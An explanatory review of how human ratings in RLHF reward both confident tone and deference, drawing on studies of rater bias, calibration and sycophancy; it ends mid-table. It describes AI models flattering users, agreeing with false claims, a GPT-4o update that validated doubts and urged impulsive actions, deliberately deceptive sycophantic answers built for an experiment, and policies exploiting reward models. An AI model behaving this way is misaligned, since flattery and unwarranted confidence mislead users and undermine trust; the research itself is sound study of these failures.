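# Human raters who reward both confidence and deference: the conflicting signals in preference training

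## How do human ratings train a language model, and what are the two demands?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. A developer collects many thousands of these choices and adjusts the model so that it writes more answers of the kind people chose. Two papers from 2022 describe its use in general-purpose assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 had previously been trained to continue text from the internet. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used it at Anthropic to train a conversational assistant.

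A rater, or annotator, is anyone who compares or scores answers in this way, whether a paid worker or a user voting in a chat window. Studies find that raters tend to favour answers that sound confident and, more weakly and less consistently, answers that side with the user. A model trained on their choices therefore faces two demands, which sometimes conflict.

Suppose an assistant correctly tells a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. It's Sydney." The assistant can stand firm and repeat that the capital is Canberra, or it can defer to the user by apologising and agreeing that it is Sydney. A rater choosing between these replies must decide whether firmness or deference matters more or, ideally, which reply is true.

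### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Before raters compare any answers, the developer needs a starting model that can produce them. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. A prompt is whatever the model receives before it writes. In the Canberra case, it includes the original question, the first answer and the user's objection.

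The starting model then writes two replies to one prompt, and a rater picks one. The two replies and the rater's choice form a preference pair. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine replies at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. A pair therefore counts the same whether the rater found the Canberra reply somewhat better or the Sydney reply outrageous.

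Reinforcement learning needs a judgement on every answer the model tries out, far more than people could supply. Developers therefore train a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives back a single number, the answer's score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

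P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = score of A − score of B

Suppose the reply that keeps to Canberra scores 2 and the reply that switches to Sydney scores 1. The difference is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

Fitting works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores. The reward model begins with more or less arbitrary scores, and each preference pair raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The change is larger when the model had given the rater's choice a lower probability. In the example, the training penalty (minus the logarithm of that probability) is 0.31 if the rater picked Canberra and 1.31 if the rater picked Sydney. If 73 out of 100 raters pick Canberra, the difference between the two scores settles near 1. Bai and colleagues compared such predictions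 with choices they had kept out of training, and the predictions matched very well for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

Raters often disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues measured about 63% agreement between their own researchers and their crowdworkers, where chance would give 50%. A model trained on such noisy data can still pick up a small bias, because over tens of thousands of pairs, errors in opposite directions cancel while a slight preference that most raters share adds up.

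The scores also have no natural zero point. Adding ten to all of them changes none of the predicted choices. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero. Lambert explains the practical consequence in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

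Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, also lets them vote that both answers are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Visitors had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. A preference pair records only which reply is better, so the rater still picks a winner when one reply to the Sydney user caves in and the other sneers.

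With a reward model in hand, the developer returns to the language model. It writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. No rater takes part in this step; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. Left to itself, the process would go wrong, because the reward model has learned only from answers of the kind that raters saw, and a language model that strays far from these can find answers that score well and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying. The quantity that training raises is roughly

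score − β × log(P_new / P_start)

where P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets how much straying costs. If training has made a reply ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 from its score. Averaged over the model's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

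A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, mostly used 16 answers. Selecting from that many can make a rare behavior common. Suppose one reply in ten switches to saying the capital is Sydney, and the reward model scores those replies highest. About 81% of 16-answer batches will then contain at least one such reply, and the user will see it.

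Human raters no longer supply the whole signal. Lambert, describing practice as of 2026, reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use another AI model as the judge or adopt an existing reward model. For the newest models, the balance between human and AI judgements is not publicly known. In mathematics and some instruction-following tasks, a program can check the answers and automatically mark the correct one as preferred. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture for ChatGPT, which weights and combines separate reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A program with an answer key can mark "Sydney" wrong, but it is much less useful for deciding how firmly to say so or how to treat a user who has just objected. The preferences of raters or AI judges can still have a lot of influence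 on those decisions.

### Who does the rating

The person choosing between the two Canberra replies might be the one who typed "It's Sydney" or a stranger reading the exchange afterwards, depending on how the developer collects ratings.

Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers who both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. At each turn, a worker typed a message, saw two replies, chose the "more helpful and honest" one, and continued from there. About twenty prolific workers produced some 80% of the data at one stage. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. They also didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. A worker who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney, and objects when the model says otherwise, would then judge the replies to their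 own objection, probably without looking anything up.

Users who vote also judge replies to their own messages, but nobody has hired or screened them. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted more than 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgements. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. The site turns votes into a public ranking of models using the Bradley-Terry model and the closely related Elo system from chess, so the arithmetic is the same as in a reward model, even when nobody trains on the result. ChatGPT users can also give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses those signals to train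 its models, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labelers mostly judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, so they had to infer what a stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeler's reading may differ from the user's real intention. But a labeler, unlike the user, has no pride invested in a mistaken claim the user makes.

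Lambert mentions a suggestion, inspired by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the OpenAI paper, that the person who writes a prompt perhaps should not judge the answers, because the writer may favor answers that agree with them. Whether separating the two roles is worth the practical difficulty is an open question. In a conversation of several turns, someone has to choose a reply on the spot before the next message can be written, and the obvious person to do it is the one typing.

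### Confidence and deference

Confident authority means stating an answer firmly, as an expert would, without hedging or admitting limits, whether or not the answer is right. Sometimes this is appropriate. The evidence that Canberra is Australia's capital is very strong, so the model should say so flatly, and "it may be Canberra, though sources could differ" would mislead the user about how certain the answer is. But the model doesn't know enough to tell a stranger just as firmly which of two job offers to accept.

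Calibration is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. A model is well calibrated at 90% if about 90% of the answers it labels "90% sure" are correct. If only 70% are correct, the model is overconfident, meaning that it expresses more certainty than its accuracy supports. It was overconfident even in the answers it got right, so researchers usually have to look at many answers to judge calibration.

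Deference means yielding to the user's stated view, preference or objection. Much of it is warranted because the user is right, has given a good reason, or is describing their own tastes and goals. If the assistant says Australia's capital is Sydney and the user objects that it is Canberra, the assistant should give way. It should also accept that a user would rather spend a holiday in Sydney than in Canberra, since that is a matter of taste.

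Sycophancy is unwarranted deference, in which the model agrees with or praises the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Switching to Sydney is a clear case, but other cases involve no disputed fact. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The wording of a reply often isn't enough to tell sycophancy from warranted agreement. "You're right, I apologise" is sycophantic only if the user's objection was wrong. An experiment that only counts how often a model agrees therefore measures deference, and the experimenter also needs to know who was right to measure sycophancy.

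Pushback, such as the Sydney user's objection, may come with or without a reason. The Sydney user gave no reason, so the objection shows only what the user believes, and that should not change the answer on a fact this well documented. Pushback without a reason can still matter in other cases. A user who objects to a claim about their own workplace probably has information the model lacks, so it is sensible for the assistant to ask about it or reconsider the claim.

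To find out how much raters reward confidence or deference, researchers estimate a win-rate effect, which is the change in an answer's chance of being preferred when it has a given feature and other measured features are held equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if firmness adds 0.2 to an answer's score and the two answers are otherwise level, the firm one wins 55% of the time instead of 50%, an effect of five percentage points. If the answer already leads by 1, the same 0.2 raises its chance only from 73% to 77%. Holding other features equal matters because raters are also known to favor long answers and certain kinds of formatting. If the firm answers in a dataset are also the longer ones, a preference for length will look like a preference for confidence.

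## Do raters reward answers that sound confident?

To separate an answer's tone from its other qualities, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had each of five models answer the same requests in different tones. They put a hidden instruction before each request. In one version they told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and in another to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and practical instructions, such as how to make sloe gin.

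Crowdworkers who could not see the hidden instructions marked the errors in each answer. The three researchers then checked a sample more carefully to estimate how many errors there really were. Each group found factual errors in the following shares of answers:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

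The crowdworkers misjudged which answers had more factual errors. They marked about three times as many in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in the authoritative answers. The crowdworkers marked 57% as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only 9% as many in the authoritative ones.

The researchers' own error rates are rough estimates. They checked about 300 answers for each kind of error, spread over five styles, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% may come from only seven or eight answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two groups on authoritative answers is far too wide to be due to chance in sampling.

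In an earlier part of the same study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much factual errors affect a rater's overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and a different group scored the same answers for quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates how many points each kind of error takes off the score and drops the kinds that don't help to predict it. Six kinds remained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while getting facts wrong or misstating the request lowered it much less. Raters may still care about truth, because the people giving the scores weren't told to check facts and couldn't penalise errors they hadn't noticed.

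Authoritative answers received slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones, and cautious answers received the lowest. Across all the answers, rated assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this could partly be because good answers sound assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because the models came from different developers and Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked, had also trained Command on preference scores, using another method.

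### A penalty for doubt more than a bonus for certainty

Raters may have given cautious answers low scores because they dislike doubt, because they like certainty, or both. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the two separately by counting "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure". They call an answer with neither a plain statement.

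They searched for these phrases in four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So raters tended to reject hedged answers, but they didn't favor phrases like "I'm certain".

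The effect is small. If there are as many chosen texts as rejected ones, those percentages mean that texts with a weakener won about 47% of the time and texts with a strengthener about 48%. In direct comparisons, weakeners won 8% less often than strengtheners and 9% less often than plain statements, while plain statements won 9% more often than strengtheners. These margins don't fit neatly on a single Bradley-Terry scale, where the other two would imply that weakeners lose to plain statements by about 17 points. The pairs probably also differed in ways that Zhou and colleagues did not control for. Still, voters on Chatbot Arena showed a similar dislike of admitted limits, and an open reward model trained on these datasets gave hedged openings its lowest scores.

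Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to the three kinds of answer. Twenty-five participants saw hard questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". They could rely on the reply or say they would look the answer up. They relied on strengtheners and plain statements nearly 90% of the time, and on weakeners about 10% of the time. A plain statement such as "The capital is Canberra" already sounds confident, so adding "I'm certain" makes little difference. A model can therefore satisfy a preference for confidence by leaving out its doubts.

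Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, mostly with prompts that asked for some expression of certainty or step-by-step reasoning. About 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty (a strengthener) and 14% an expression of uncertainty (a weakener). Of the answers with a strengthener, 47% were wrong.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested three models from 2024 in five languages and found wide differences in how often their emphatic answers were wrong. The error rate was about 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's rate was lowest in English, at 11%, and highest in Mandarin, at 18%.

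### How users respond when a model admits doubt

Experiments show that hedges can make people more careful with answers that may be wrong. *Why Bother Me Again?*, a 2026 paper on what users want from personal AI agents, summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which a model prefaced its search answers with first-person hedges. The hedges made users' own answers more accurate, but lowered their confidence in the model's answers and their willingness to act on them. A developer who judged answers by how much users trusted them might therefore remove the hedges, even though they improved users' accuracy.

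How people respond to hedges depends partly on whether the hedges fall in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a collaborative task in which people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong turns when it expressed no doubt. When the experimenters added a hedge to exactly the wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. A real system has to guess where it is wrong, and when hedges followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them landed on wrong turns. Acceptance of the correct turns that it mistakenly hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though the drop across all correct turns was not statistically significant. A rater who has seen many misplaced hedges might reasonably come to find them annoying.

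The way an answer expresses uncertainty also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces, made people agree with the AI more often. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge in Japanese conveys less doubt. English-speaking raters' reactions to "I think" may therefore poorly predict how much doubt a Japanese user will hear in the equivalent Japanese phrase.

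These experiments measured whether people relied on answers, not whether they preferred them. A user may appreciate a warning that leads them to look something up. Psychologists have studied preferences between human advisers more directly and for longer.

### Confident human advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Both predicted the direction of 24 stocks and got the same number right, according to an early account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

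Price and Stone describe a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct calls participants thought the adviser had made. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they found fewer errors in answers that sounded authoritative.

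Confident speakers can lose this advantage when people discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript in which the key witness was either sure or unsure, and either did or did not get a time wrong. They found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did. In the other, 103 participants at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, but switched to the less confident one after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

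In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun reconciled these results by varying how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. In their second study, 377 participants guessed people's weights from photographs, heard an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guesses. Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure, and modest ones about 30%.

When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, accuracy determined how far they followed the advice, and the adviser who was confident and wrong got the lowest credibility ratings. Without that feedback, accuracy made no difference. Participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a modest one's.

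In a third condition, participants could check whether their adviser's confidence was justified by buying feedback with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. Having a confident adviser made them less likely to check. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a modest one.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a milder version of this pattern with chatbots. They showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators had a small effect on first impressions, but this effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right. The confident chatbot therefore did not lose extra credibility the way Tenney and colleagues' witnesses did. However, one of the eight people whom the researchers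 interviewed separately said that a confident error would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI.

### Why raters might mark doubt down

Raters may object to hedged answers for being unhelpful. "I'm not sure, maybe Canberra" is less useful to someone filling in a form than "Canberra", even when both are right. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to answer cautiously raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. They left refusals out when they compared error rates, but the remaining answers can still be vague or send the user elsewhere. One cautious reply about sloe gin explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which would deserve a low score whatever its tone.

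The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), whose 11 studies with 4,806 participants separated an adviser's manner from the uncertainty of the advice. As Price and Stone had found, participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a judgement that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

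In a later set of studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were usually at least as willing to adopt an adviser's numerical forecast over their own when it included a confidence interval as when it didn't. An estimate such as "70% likely" or "between 10 and 15" gives the listener information about the event, while "I'm not sure" expresses only the speaker's doubt. Many of the weakeners that Zhou and colleagues counted express only doubt, so the penalty they found may not apply to a well-stated probability. But Gaertig and Simmons studied human advisers forecasting events that nobody could yet know. Raters may be less forgiving when a chatbot gives a 70% probability for a known fact, such as the capital of Australia.

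Ratings of real chatbot answers offer some support for the same idea. In the PRISM dataset, 1,394 people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models and scored two to four competing answers on a 100-point slider. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to show qualities such as compassion, reasoning and nuance. Reasoning and nuance usually occurred together, so the researchers combined them into one variable, which was the strongest predictor of a high score.

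Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a ten-point rise in this variable increased an answer's odds of ranking first by 18%. Converting their coefficient, 1.036, in the usual way gives about 11%, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 53%. The effect was larger in conversations about controversial topics and smaller among people who thought it important for AI to reflect their own values.

This counts against the idea that raters just want a short, forceful verdict. But the classifier counts an answer as nuanced if it includes several points of view or useful context, and an answer can do that while sounding confident. Raters who like answers that cover different views may still dislike a model that admits it doesn't know.

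Some of the penalty may come from the word "I". *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in chatbots, reports that people tend to prefer answers that sound less human, and that this tendency is stronger in PRISM than in another collection of chatbot conversations. This could help explain why plain statements beat both "I'm certain it's Canberra" and "I'm not sure, maybe Canberra" in Zhou and colleagues' data, but not why the hedged version lost to the certain one.

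Raters probably miss errors partly because they have little time. Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the worker had to read a request and two answers and look for seven kinds of error in each answer. Workers seem to have relied partly on a general impression. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different request, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual.

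Giving raters more time might not be enough if they check confident answers less, as Sah and colleagues' participants did. Drawing their attention to errors does seem to help a little, since Hosking and colleagues' workers gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely when they had just gone through the list of errors.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge can also be reasonable. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue when they have no other information, and stop relying on it once they see how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. Confidence was somewhat informative in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, where answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%. It misled people in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, because a hidden instruction set the tone of the answers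 regardless of whether they were right. Training that rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is right could make confidence less informative in the same way.

People can learn how far to trust a model's tone if they find out when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of a game in which they gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When the AI agent sounded confident only when it was right, players made the correct choice in 97% of rounds. When it gave five confident wrong answers early on, players made the correct choice in only 86% of the rounds where its tone matched its accuracy.

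Without such feedback, a model's past accuracy may not affect whether people agree with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants finally argued for a wrong answer. Participants who had never learned which earlier answers were right agreed with a brief hint from a previously helpful assistant 19% of the time and with one from a previously unhelpful assistant 16% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters who compare pairs of answers are usually in the same position, since nobody tells them afterwards which answer was true.

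## Do raters reward answers that give way to the user?

On average, raters slightly prefer answers that side with the user. It is hard to tell whether they are rewarding flattery, because users are often right.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They took 15,000 random pairs from the part where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They then used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences.

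The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices. This works like the Bradley-Terry model, except that the difference between two answers' scores is a sum of feature effects. If one answer is more polite than the other, for example, its lead grows by a fixed amount. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what such a model can learn from these choices.

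No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. When the user insists on Sydney, the reply that sticks with Canberra gains from being truthful and loses from contradicting the user. If those effects were equal, they would cancel out, and the choice would depend on other features, such as which reply was better written.

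The regression included politeness, friendliness and empathy as separate features, so the effect of matching the user's views doesn't just reflect a liking for courteous answers, as long as GPT-4 could tell these qualities apart. But none of the features recorded whether the user was right, so the regression measures deference rather than sycophancy.

### Convincing answers to mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which agreeing with the user was meant to always be a mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "all bacteria have the same shape and size" to harder ones such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". About half came from either TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, or a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception as their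 own belief and asked for a comment.

The researchers prepared three kinds of answer. One only corrected the user, with a line such as "I don't think that's right." Another corrected the user and explained why. The third was sycophantic and argued that the user was right. To make the sycophantic answers as convincing as possible, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

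For each misconception, five crowdworkers chose between the explained correction and the sycophantic answer, for a total of 1,330 choices. They had not written the prompts, received only minimal instructions, and were told not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers measured difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each misconception was to be true.

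The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar problem. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. It scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. But that comparison was between a persuasive paragraph and a single unexplained sentence, so the model may have been rewarding the explanation rather than the agreement.

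The crowdworkers' choices probably reflect what they knew more than a liking for flattery. The mistaken belief was someone else's, and they chose the false answer more often when the error was harder to spot. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since the researchers acknowledge that some of the statements may be true. The hardest group includes the claim that learning music helps boost your thinking.

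### Was the user right?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked whether the user was right in ordinary preference data. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. In Community Alignment, which its creators designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

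An AI grader first labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. "No, the capital is Canberra" would be near the bottom, and "You're right, it's Sydney" would be at the top. A neutral answer scores 3, and one that leaves out a concern it should have raised scores 4. Three of the researchers also labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority label 92% of the time.

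For each dataset, the researchers calculated a margin. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
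| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

A tie in agreeability was the most common result in all three datasets, so agreeability could not have decided the choice in many pairs. When the two answers did differ, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Ratings from two other AI graders gave margins in the same direction.

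Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, the margin does not control for other features of the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the model that agrees more may also write better. An answer that supports a correct claim may contain fewer errors than one that disputes it.

If raters simply liked flattery, they should reward agreement even when the user is wrong. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the pairs by the validity and subject of the user's claim. These are some of the resulting margins, in percentage points:

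| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement with valid claims much more than agreement with invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, the margin for invalid moral claims was slightly negative, meaning the preferred answer more often pushed back. Annotators there also tended to prefer pushback when users made unsupported claims about themselves (−7.7 points). Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, more than they favoured agreement with either kind of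 valid claim in the table.

The Arena figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported a margin for any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, chance alone could move a margin of this size by about 13 points in either direction. That would still leave the Arena margin above zero, but small margins such as −2.3 and +3.4 may not differ from zero. Second, an AI model judged which moral claims were invalid, and some voters may have preferred the agreeable answer because they disagreed with the model's moral judgment.

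The researchers also counted how often answers failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Preferred answers did this only slightly more often than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally often in Community Alignment.

Raters favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement. The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect. The margin in favour of agreement was higher for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points against 7.8), lower in HH-RLHF (2.9 against 12.5), and near zero for both in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because they put raters in different roles. Arena visitors pick the answer they personally prefer, while Community Alignment annotators may think more deliberately about values.

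These results count against the idea that raters generally like flattery, since much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Human ratings could still encourage sycophancy in two ways. First, some groups of raters, such as Arena voters judging moral claims, do seem to reward agreement with users who are wrong. Second, even if raters reward agreement only when it is deserved, a model may learn to associate agreement itself with reward if most users in the dataset are right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

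Raters need not be the only source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also study AI judges and personalization as causes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three open models were, on average, about as sycophantic before preference training as they were at the end.

### Sympathy and accepted premises

Someone who asks for advice about a relationship may not make any claim that a grader could check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore measured three ways in which an answer can protect a user's self-image:

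- Validation means acknowledging the user's emotions, as in "your feelings are valid".
- Indirectness means making suggestions, such as "you might want to try", rather than telling the user what to do.
- Framing means accepting the premise of the question instead of challenging it.

GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels for each quality matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

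The researchers compared preferred with rejected answers in four datasets. Three of them, PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback, supplied about 1,400 requests for personal advice. PRISM contributed about two thirds of these requests. UltraFeedback, whose scores come from an AI model rather than people, contributed only 99. Across the three datasets, preferred answers validated the user's emotions more often than rejected ones (38% versus 33%) and used indirect language more often (58% versus 54%). Framing did not differ significantly.

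The fourth dataset was HH-RLHF, from which the researchers drew 10,000 pairs. Preferred answers were again slightly more validating, at 5% against 4%, and more indirect, at 47% against 41%. But half of these pairs came from comparisons about helpfulness and half from comparisons about harmlessness, and the two halves gave very different results:

| Share of answers that... | Helpfulness: preferred | Helpfulness: rejected | Harmlessness: preferred | Harmlessness: rejected |
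|---|---|---|---|---|
| used indirect language | 45% | 51% | 49% | 31% |
| accepted the user's premise | 79% | 60% | 31% | 49% |

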